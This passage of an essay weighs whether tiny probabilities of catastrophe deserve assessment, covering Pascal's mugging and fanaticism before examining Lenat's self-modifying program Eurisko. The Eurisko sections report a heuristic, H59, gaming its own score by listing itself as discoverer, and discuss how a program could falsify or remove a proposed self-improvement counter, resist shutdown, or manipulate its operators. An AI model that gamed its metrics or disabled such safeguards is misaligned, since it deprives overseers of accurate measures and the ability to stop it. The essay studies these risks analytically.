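The formula also shows where further work is useful. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Reducing that number further would be useless. A separate argument for the same conclusion could help a great deal, because if two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a second team try to show that the danger is real.

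Whether a second check is worth paying for depends mainly on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the first assessment is flawed. Suppose the first assessment puts the risk at one in a trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If P(X|not A) is one in a thousand, a $5 million check with an even chance of preventing the disaster would save lives at about $1,200 each. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion, each life saved would cost about $600 million.

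## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

The calculations so far have multiplied the loss by its probability, however small. Expected value theory ranks every option this way, and few people object when the odds are ordinary. But when the probability is small enough and the stakes are large enough, this method favours choices that nearly everybody finds absurd. A critic can fairly ask whether assessing a one-in-a-million danger is one of those choices.

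### Pascal's mugging

The best-known absurd case comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

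The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose the chance that he is telling the truth is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that chance by 3^^^^3 deaths still gives roughly 3^^^^3 expected deaths, so expected value theory favours paying him.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI would give in to the stranger's threat. One formal method of assigning probabilities makes a hypothesis less likely the longer its shortest description is. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, the stranger can increase the stakes much faster than the probability falls, so a machine that followed the method strictly would pay him, even though a person would laugh. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

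Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a trade for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. That chance of that many days is worth 100 days on average, so Pascal expects to come out 99 days ahead. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

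### A chain of good trades

It is hard to find a principle for refusing the mugger that doesn't give bad results in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

In their example, a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years and works with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and keeps making offers of this kind. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99.

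After 693 swaps, the ticket is as likely to fail as to work. After about 12,700, its chance of working is three in a million, the limit Pearl Buck reported for Compton. After about 36,800, its chance falls to the odds Pascal gave the mugger. The owner dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

A theory that supports the whole series is reckless. It implies that for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some larger payoff that would be better to have at that probability. Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good.

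A theory that rejects one of the swaps is timid. It implies that, at some point in the series, no increase in the payoff could make up for a slight fall in probability. The remaining option is to have non-transitive preferences, holding that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

The proof does not depend on the numbers in the story and can start from any sure payoff. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in payoff more than compensates for any small drop in probability. A finite number of such drops can take the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

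Non-transitive preferences invite exploitation. If the owner of the last ticket prefers the first, the devil can sell the first back to her for a fee and start again. Timidity seems more sensible at first, but it also conflicts with plausible judgements. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and some timid theory ranks this as no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. It would surely be an improvement if a winning ticket instead saved 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. Changing those figures to 100,000 and 998 would be another improvement. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts each change as an improvement has to reject the timid ranking.

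### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably differ.

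Buffon and Condorcet would both have ignored a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, even though it amounted to about 6,900 expected deaths in 1945. That is a strong reason to think their thresholds are too high. Monton's threshold is six billion times lower than Compton's supposed limit, and it excludes the mugger's offer by only a factor of five. If Pascal had given the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping his word, Monton's threshold would not have excluded the offer. Kosonen doubts that any threshold can rule out all the objectionable gambles without also ruling out acceptable ones.

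Monton argues that maximising expected value works well in the long run, but that nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until it succeeds. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) grants that this has some force when people are deciding about their own lives. He replies that in morality many people take gambles, so their gains and losses can average out. This reply works better for charity than for extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone ends the series of gambles. But that is a reason to be more cautious about existential risks rather than to ignore them.

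The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends the weaker view that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. Nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so he thinks every decision rule needs a margin of error, including the rule that people may ignore outcomes with probability zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin too. If people may ignore probabilities below some small number, they may also ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and so on up to 1. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the margin is always smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome, at least when the number of outcomes is finite. That version avoids the objection only because it doesn't let people ignore the mugger's promise.

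It is also hard to decide what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number and pays that many dollars. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but each result has a tiny probability, so someone who ignored every result that unlikely would have nothing left to evaluate. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring results before applying the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas instead suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

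Kosonen thinks the second repair deals with this problem but leaves people open to exploitation. Her example is about a closely related view, on which people ignore whatever they know will not happen, but it also applies to thresholds. Ticket A pays a huge prize for matching all seven numbers in a lottery, and ticket B pays a modest prize for matching at least five. Suppose A's chance of winning is below the threshold and B's is above it, so you value only B. You hold B, and you know that if you match five numbers, someone will offer to exchange it for A. By then A's chance will have risen above the threshold, and you'll accept. But today you regard A as worthless, so you would pay to cancel the future offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing it.

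Her asteroid example matters more for existential risk. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would very probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires. The same problem arises with dangerous actions. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of destroying the world. Under Buffon's threshold each could ignore the danger, but if the risks are independent, the chance that one of them destroys the world is about 63 per cent.

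One could apply the threshold to all the experiments together. Kosonen objects that what each agent ought to do would then depend on the choices facing other agents, including distant ones it cannot affect. That seems acceptable when all the experiments threaten the same planet. A laboratory then couldn't dismiss a danger just because its own contribution is small.

### Limiting the stakes

The mugger's offer works because he can always promise more. If utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts in a decision, has an upper limit, then beyond some point his larger promises add almost no utility. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply such a limit.

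Suppose utility is capped at the value of 120 trillion happy days, roughly what the 8.2 billion people now alive would enjoy if each had 40 happy years left. At Pascal's odds, the mugger's best possible promise would be worth about 1 per cent of the wallet. A one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying would still count as a loss of 120 million happy days. A limit on utility can therefore justify refusing the mugger without weakening the case for assessing a one-in-a-million danger.

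The limit causes trouble in other cases. Kosonen notes that under the limit, there is some very large number of lives for which saving that many for certain would be better than almost certainly saving a larger number, however large. The value of an action would also depend on how close the universe already was to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could hardly become trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

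### Lowering the probability as the stakes rise

Another possibility is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger does not object, as Baumann (2009) observes in *Counting on numbers*, but moves on to magic, where it is less obvious that a larger promise is harder to keep.

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a version called the leverage penalty. If a mugger threatens N people, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to the rest. The chance that you are in that position should therefore be about 1 in N, on top of any other reasons for doubt. Multiplying the stakes by this probability cancels out N. If the chance that the mugger has magic powers is one in a quadrillion before the penalty, the expected loss is a quadrillionth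 of a life whether he threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3.

The leverage penalty is an elegant way to deal with the mugger, but Yudkowsky criticised it because it might also penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. The physicists at Berkeley in 1942 are an example. There were about eight of them in a world of 2.3 billion people, so a strict penalty would have put the chance that everyone's fate depended on them at about 1 in 290 million before they did any physics. Yet they knew they were designing an atomic bomb, which put them in an unusual position, and that position was no reason to think that nitrogen wouldn't burn.

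Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should adjust very large estimates of a project's value towards what they believed beforehand. For example, if the true values of similar projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + X²). This falls as X rises above 1. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001.

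The adjustment is sensible for a charity's rough estimate of its own effectiveness. For catastrophes, though, the result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible from the start. The probability of a value at least ten standard deviations above the average is below 1 in 10²². Somebody who expected a few events to be vastly worse than the rest, as has been true of wars and epidemics, would use a different curve and might shrink the estimate much less.

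### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is better than accepting any of these alternatives. He illustrates fanaticism with a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into an exotic form of computing. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He concludes that the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

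He doesn't trust the intuition that this is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, participants would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people ignore a probability as high as 1 per cent, their urge to ignore a much smaller one is poor evidence that they should.

His most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation about which historians know little. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and thinks that a particular long-shot gamble is no better than a sure gain. The total value of the world also includes the value of whatever happened in the Indus Valley, which neither option can change. If she is uncertain enough about that value, and her uncertainty is distributed in the right way, the gamble has at least as good a chance as the sure gain of reaching any given total,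 and a better chance of reaching some totals. She must then prefer the gamble, unless she gives up a principle that hardly anyone denies. But she also knows that if she learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would go back to thinking the gamble no better, whatever she had learned.

This is a problem for people who reject fanaticism. The same mathematics also gives some support for taking small risks seriously without relying on expected value. According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that realistic uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets provides this support for many gambles with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

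Fanaticism also has troubling implications, as Kosonen illustrates in another dialogue. Satan offers Pascal a minute chance of a vast number of happy planets. In return, everyone on Earth will almost certainly suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will come back and repeat the offer. Pascal accepts because the expected value is excellent, and he intends to accept again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every finite payoff. Fanaticism therefore doesn't necessarily support assessing tiny existential risks, since a consistent fanatic might refuse to pay for an assessment of atmospheric ignition and spend the money on exotic computing instead.

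### Tiny probabilities on both sides

The traditional reply to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God, is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. For each far-fetched reward for belief, one can invent an equal reward for disbelief. One can give the same reply to the mugging, because some other being might kill 3^^^^3 people if you did pay the stranger.

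It is easy to claim that the two sides cancel when the rewards are infinite, because infinities are hard to tell apart, but finite amounts would have to match exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that they wouldn't, because people carry out their threats more often than chance would predict. Another answered that this pattern might not apply to a being who claims not to be a person. If 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, even the slightest imbalance determines the decision, and nobody has a reliable way to judge which side is larger.

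Real dangers can have opposing possibilities too, since delaying or abandoning a project also carries risks. But the physicists in 1942 could explain how a bomb might ignite the air, and nobody had a comparable explanation of how not building one would do so. When it is less obvious whether going ahead or stopping is riskier, an assessment is a way to find out, whereas stopping without one assumes the answer.

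### Whether the case for an assessment is a mugging

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) objects to calling every argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes "Pascal's mugging". The name obscures very large differences in probability. Three in a million is 30 billion times as likely as the mugger's promise in Bostrom's version. An American driver who wears a seat belt for a ten-mile trip is guarding against a roughly one in ten million chance of death, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging.

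The assessment rule can lead to muggings if future lives count. If only people now alive count, a $5 million assessment is worth its cost only when the probability of catastrophe is at least about one in 11 billion, which is about 900,000 times the mugger's odds of one in 10 quadrillion. But if we include the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom thought possible, and give the assessment an even chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would save half a life on average even at the mugger's odds. That is $10 million per expected life saved, less than the $13 million that the US Department of Transportation accepts, so under the rule the assessment would be worth paying for.

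In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a realistic but infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. People who support assessing one-in-a-trillion dangers for the sake of the distant future need to answer this argument, but those who support assessing a one-in-a-million danger for the sake of people alive today do not. Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat the general case for caring about the far future, although it may change which projects deserve support.

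The mugger also adjusts his promise to suit his victim. When Pascal names a probability, the mugger raises the reward until the trade looks good, and he could come back the next day and do it again. Teller couldn't make up for a weak argument in 1942 by increasing the immediate loss, because it was limited by the number of people on Earth. The money and time spent on an assessment are also limited, at least if someone fixes the budget and deadline in advance. Without such limits, a determined critic could keep imagining new flaws and asking for another review, and the process would start to resemble a mugging. A request for a second assessment should therefore include a specific reason to doubt the first.

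Pascal learns nothing by paying the mugger about whether the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to come from, exists. An assessment can settle its question, or come close, as the work on atmospheric ignition did. But a danger is much closer to the mugger's story if nothing about it can be calculated or measured.

### Yudkowsky's 1 per cent

Yudkowsky does not think that concern about AI depends on tiny probabilities. In a later online exchange with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, he put the chance that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". He added that if someone could make a good argument that it was below about 1 per cent, "that's low enough, we'll drop the AI business from consideration" until people had dealt with the more realistic dangers. He gave no calculation for the 10 per cent in that comment, so the figure shows only what he believed.

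The 1 per cent is a limit for choosing between causes when money and attention are scarce. He set it there because, at that level, other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, would deserve the extra effort more. The limit would move if those risks turned out to be larger or smaller. He can't have meant that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is negligible, because it amounts to 82 million expected deaths among people now alive.

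This can be reconciled with his complaint in *Creating Friendly AI* about Eurisko, whose risk he thought tiny, if the two positions answer different questions. Someone deciding what to work on for the next ten years should compare AI with nanotechnology and choose the greater danger. Lenat was deciding whether to run a program he had already written, and a greater danger elsewhere would not have been a reason to skip a brief check of it.

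But the earlier argument is still open to the charge of being a Pascal's mugging, despite the later remark. Judging that AI in general has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone does not make it more likely that one program from the early 1980s would have done so. The case for checking Eurisko depends on how small the risk from that program was, whether anyone could describe how the disaster would happen, and how much effort the check would have taken.

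## Eurisko and the case for assessing early self-improving programs

Whether Lenat should have checked Eurisko before he ran it depends partly on how the program worked and how far it got. He first planned it in 1976, after writing AM, a program that discovered concepts in elementary mathematics. AM altered short definitions written in LISP, a programming language. Given the definition of a set whose members are all sets, it could replace "set" with "list" and explore the broader concept. LISP can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so small changes often produced something useful. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) identifies AM's main limitation as its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

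### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored each concept in a data structure called a unit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares a unit to a box with slots for information. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the kinds of weapon the gun belonged to, the damage it did, and its Worth, a score between 0 and 1,000. The gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make the gun useless.

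Heuristics were units too, with slots for the conditions under which they applied and the actions they took. A heuristic that edited units could therefore edit other heuristics. Lenat gives the example of H12, a heuristic with a good record. Eurisko applied another heuristic, which was to generalise anything with a good record, and made a new version of H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in one of its conditions. The new version passed a quick test of relevance more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It followed each of these only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually retained two. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

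Eurisko kept an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority, for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. The program picked a topic, took the highest-rated task, applied the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded the results and how long the work took. Lenat stored this routine as units too, so that Eurisko could rewrite it.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko had its best-known success in a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic ships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 units by hand to describe it, and Eurisko then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules.

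Lenat started the program with a fleet of 20 large ships, much like the fleets most human players brought to the 1981 national tournament. Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with dozens of small weapons each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. After five exchanges, the opponent had none left. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the features the fleet had exploited, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships.

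Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat acknowledged that such tricks had little to do with real naval design.

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko about 40 per cent. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time, and after every 12 hours or so he reviewed the results, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He believed that neither could have won alone, which is plausible, but he describes no unsupervised run that would test it.

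According to a wiki article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers told Lenat after the second win that they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

### Where the self-improvement stopped

Eurisko's changes to itself were much less successful than its fleets. Lenat had stored the control routine as units so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always produced bugs. When he gave it units describing LISP functions, it found a few changes that sped up its own code and many that were useless or harmful. At one point it learned to overwrite basic LISP objects and destroyed the environment it was running in.

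Eurisko also found ways to score well without doing anything useful. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat was excited until he saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program in protected code that the rest could not modify. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the program had written, and by chance it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

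In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours. Lenat judged that 200 of them were interesting and that 11 of these were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat blamed much of the difficulty on how he had first written the heuristics. A small change to a long block of code usually breaks it. Over six years, he and later the program itself divided the heuristics into more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and changes began to work again. But people still had to describe each new subject in suitable units. Alex_Altair and colleagues write that the need to enter so many concepts by hand led him to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts.

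Other researchers could not easily check Lenat's results. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies to explain why it had succeeded and failed. Lenat had declined to release Eurisko's source code, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 blog post, complained that nobody seemed to have seriously tried to confirm its results. However, Ken Haase had built a reimplementation called Cyrano at MIT in the 1980s. People have since recovered source code for Eurisko, but running it would not by itself reproduce the tournament wins, because Lenat's decisions about which heuristics to delete were part of the method and are not in the code.

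### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko was a kind of system that had never existed on Earth before. When Lenat first switched it on, nobody knew that AI of this type would reach a dead end, or that computers of the time were too weak for human-level intelligence, so a hard takeoff was at least theoretically possible. Nothing in the design would have guided one, so "the sole safeguard", Yudkowsky wrote, "was the impossibility of a hard takeoff".

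The same could be said of Trinity, since nothing in the bomb would have stopped the atmosphere from burning once it ignited. But physicists had at least checked for that danger, which Yudkowsky noted was later "worth a paper", while nobody seemed to have checked Eurisko.

He suggested that a similar set of calculations might apply to Eurisko, and he likened the critical mass of a bomb to the level of intelligence at which a program could take off. A weakness of the comparison is that physicists could calculate a critical mass from quantities they had measured, whereas nobody had a theory of the threshold for intelligence, either in 1981 or when he was writing. He therefore had no way to do the calculation, though he had a reason to want one.

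Eurisko also only partly passes the earlier test of which dangers deserve an assessment. The conditions were new, and people could describe part of a mechanism, since better heuristics might find still better ones. But nobody had explained how a program that designed imaginary warships would become one that people could not stop. A partial pass seems enough to justify a brief check, but not a long investigation.

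### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky also proposed a safeguard that would be easy to add to programs like Eurisko. A counter would record every self-improvement, such as a new heuristic or a better setting for some parameter. In his example, the program makes 1,000 improvements on an ordinary day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer's approval, the program alerts its programmers and stops trying to improve itself, but keeps running. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its work and shuts down.

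Programmers watching the program could approve the changes so far and let it continue at full speed. They could also leave for two weeks, because 14 ordinary days would add only 14,000 improvements. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the count after every improvement instead of once an hour, since a fast machine might improve itself a great deal in an hour.

He admitted that the counter would miss some takeoffs, such as one that took only a few very large improvements, or one in which the program reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The program might also remove the counter because it looked like a bug. A more advanced program might realise that something had switched off its self-improvement and refuse to cooperate. Even after a successful shutdown, the programmers would have a great deal of work to do before they could safely restart the program.

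The H59 episode suggests that a program could also defeat the counter without being very intelligent. A heuristic that could falsify the list of discoverers could presumably falsify a count of improvements, so the counter would have to be in protected code. The limits would also need to suit the program. Eurisko found about ten interesting mathematical concepts a day, so if only those counted as improvements, it would have taken 14 years to reach 50,000.

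Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm, but thought programmers should be present for any sudden change, whatever its cause. The counter is a way to reduce risk, not to assess it. Programmers could install it without knowing the probability of a takeoff, and it would have taken little programming.

### The argument about rebuilding Eurisko

By 2009 Yudkowsky had become more cautious. When *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* invited programmers to build an open-source version, he replied that he was glad Lenat had not published the code. He thought safe self-modification required a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. He did not think Eurisko itself was close to a takeoff, but he considered it a first step on a path that would end in disaster if people followed it far enough.

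A commenter called rwallace objected that this fear could do serious harm. He argued that humanity was confined to one planet with dwindling resources and would need better technology to survive, including software that helped people manage complexity. He imagined a young researcher who might have learned something crucial by rebuilding Eurisko, but was considering a job in video games instead for fear that it might blow up the world. He also thought that recursive self-improvement was imaginary and that Eurisko had made only trivial improvements to itself.

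Another commenter replied that most of the dangers rwallace described were slow, while AI might destroy civilisation within 30 to 100 years. A third broke rwallace's argument into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to get about 1 in 50,000. The probabilities included a 1 per cent chance that fear of AI would crucially disrupt progress and a 5 per cent chance that humanity had only a short time to make it.

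The commenter offered this as a reason to doubt the objection, but 1 in 50,000 is a large probability if humanity's survival is at stake. It is more than 200,000 times the probability at which a $5 million assessment would be worth its cost. If the estimate is right, the harm that fear of AI might do deserves an assessment too.

The objection applies mainly to Yudkowsky's 2009 position that people should not rebuild Eurisko at all. It is much weaker against his 2001 proposal, because a researcher who spent a week on a safety check and added a counter could still have rebuilt the program and learned from it.

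Another participant, asciilifeform, suspected that Eurisko was a fraud, since nobody but Lenat had seen the code. If it was a fraud, it posed less of a risk. But an assessor in 1981 could have asked Lenat for a demonstration.

### Replies from Hanson and Goertzel

In a collected debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would justify giving even a tiny chance that one project could take over the world. This is a fair demand, but looking for such reasons and finding none would already be a brief assessment.

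Eurisko had also come up earlier, in a 1998 mailing-list discussion titled *Singularity*. A critic, probably Hanson, told an admirer of the program that he had overlooked the lesson Lenat drew from it. Lenat had concluded that people had already found most of the big advances and that further progress would depend on collecting many small ones. If Lenat was right, a program like Eurisko could not improve very suddenly, because it would first have to acquire a vast amount of ordinary knowledge. But he learned this by building Eurisko, so it could not have reassured anyone beforehand.

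The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk. He rejected the stronger claim that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably undergo a hard takeoff and then probably not keep humans around. He had to reconstruct the argument for this claim because he could not find a clear statement of it. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

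Goertzel's criticism is about what would probably happen, but the argument about Eurisko depends only on a small chance of disaster. Someone could agree with everything he wrote and still think that Lenat should have spent an afternoon considering the danger.

### The 5 per cent figure

In 2014 people argued online about a report that Yudkowsky had put the chance of the Singularity (here, the arrival of superhuman AI) at 5 per cent when a researcher started up a new program. The report seems to come from *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), which Wired published on 19 April 2001. Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh within hours, and McCullagh circulated part of the correspondence as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*.

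Yudkowsky called the sentence about the 5 per cent a lie. According to the commenters, the program was Eurisko, and he had meant that 5 per cent would have been a reasonable estimate given only what people knew when Lenat first ran it. The published sentence made it sound as if Yudkowsky had made the estimate at the time. That is impossible, since McCullagh gives Yudkowsky's age as 21 and one of the units in Lenat's paper dates from 4 April 1979, before he was born.

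Even as a judgement in hindsight, 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with *Creating Friendly AI*, where he called the risk "tiny" that same month. About 4.5 billion people were alive in 1981, so a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 225 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed that figure should have stopped Lenat from running the program rather than only asking him to write a paper first.

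One commenter in 2014 thought the figure was far too high, because Cyc and other later programs had much more computing power and still came nowhere near a takeoff. Another replied that someone who knows roughly how an atomic bomb works, but not how much uranium-238 it needs, might give a 50 per cent chance that two fist-sized lumps would explode when smashed together. That estimate could be reasonable even if the lumps turned out to be far too small.

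A third person pointed out that no amount of uranium-238 would explode in this way, because a bomb needs uranium-235. The correction improves the analogy because it shows how a short conversation with an expert can bring a high estimate close to zero, and Lenat had no such expert to ask about Eurisko.

The critic admitted that he could not prove he was free of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Some evidence from the period supports a higher estimate than people would give now. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep" with surprisingly simple methods, but added that this promise had not been fulfilled. By 1981 Lenat knew that AM had stalled and that his early attempts to apply heuristics to other heuristics had repeatedly produced terrible results. Even without considering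 anything that happened later, that evidence makes 5 per cent look much too high.

### What an assessment in 1981 could have examined

An assessor could have begun with computing power. Eurisko ran on one or more Xerox 1100 workstations. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single machine could have simulated at most 39,000 battles in 1,300 hours. Lenat estimated that a ship had about 50 parameters with around 10 possible values each, which gives 10⁵⁰ designs for one ship, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships.

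Eurisko therefore tested only a minute fraction of the possible fleets, but it still found one that won. A heuristic is meant to make most of the search unnecessary, so the number of battles does not limit how good the result could be. To get a bound from computing power, the assessor would have needed to know the minimum that could support human-level intelligence, which nobody knew.

The program's records would have been more useful. Each unit recorded who or what had created it and when, so an assessor could have checked whether valuable heuristics were appearing faster as the program accumulated them. In the mathematics work, Eurisko found a valuable heuristic about every 45 hours. A steady or falling rate would have been good evidence that no takeoff was under way, although it could not have ruled out a sudden change later.

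The repeated failures to rewrite the control routine were also reassuring, since a takeoff would probably have required the program to do this well. But failures alone cannot establish a very low probability. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million failures. The chance of catastrophe would be lower than the chance of a successful change, because one such change would not usually lead to a takeoff, but nobody could have said how much lower.

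An assessor could also have asked Lenat to let Eurisko run for a few weeks without intervening. If it had accumulated heuristics like H59, that would have shown how much its progress depended on him. The same result would have been less reassuring about whether people could control the program, because H59 also showed that it could interfere with the measures they used to judge it.

Finally, the assessor could have asked what the program could affect. A machine connected to nothing outside the laboratory seems unable to do much harm, however clever its software. This would probably have been the strongest argument for safety in 1981, but Yudkowsky would not have accepted it as a firm bound on the harm. He assumed that a hostile superhuman AI would mean total loss for humanity even if it were locked in a basement with only a text terminal, presumably because it could manipulate the people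 who used it.

These checks could only have supported a judgement that a takeoff was extremely unlikely. None of them could have given a bound like the one in LA-602, because an assessor of Eurisko had no reasonable upper limit on how much one new heuristic might help the program find the next.

That judgement would still have been worth having because it would have been so cheap. Suppose the check cost $10,000 and had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If we count only the people alive in 1981 and value each life at $13 million, the check would have been worth its cost at any probability of disaster above about one in 6 billion. This leaves out delays and false alarms, which would have done little harm to one research program that Lenat could restart at any time.

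Much of the evidence came from running Eurisko, so before the first run an assessor would have had little to go on except the design and AM's record. Lenat could have done a brief check then and another, with real results to examine, before he let the program rewrite its own control routine.

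## Whether today's AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate

Yudkowsky compared Eurisko to a bomb in 2001, but nobody could say what would count as its critical mass. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he addressed the problem with a more exact comparison, to the first nuclear reactor.

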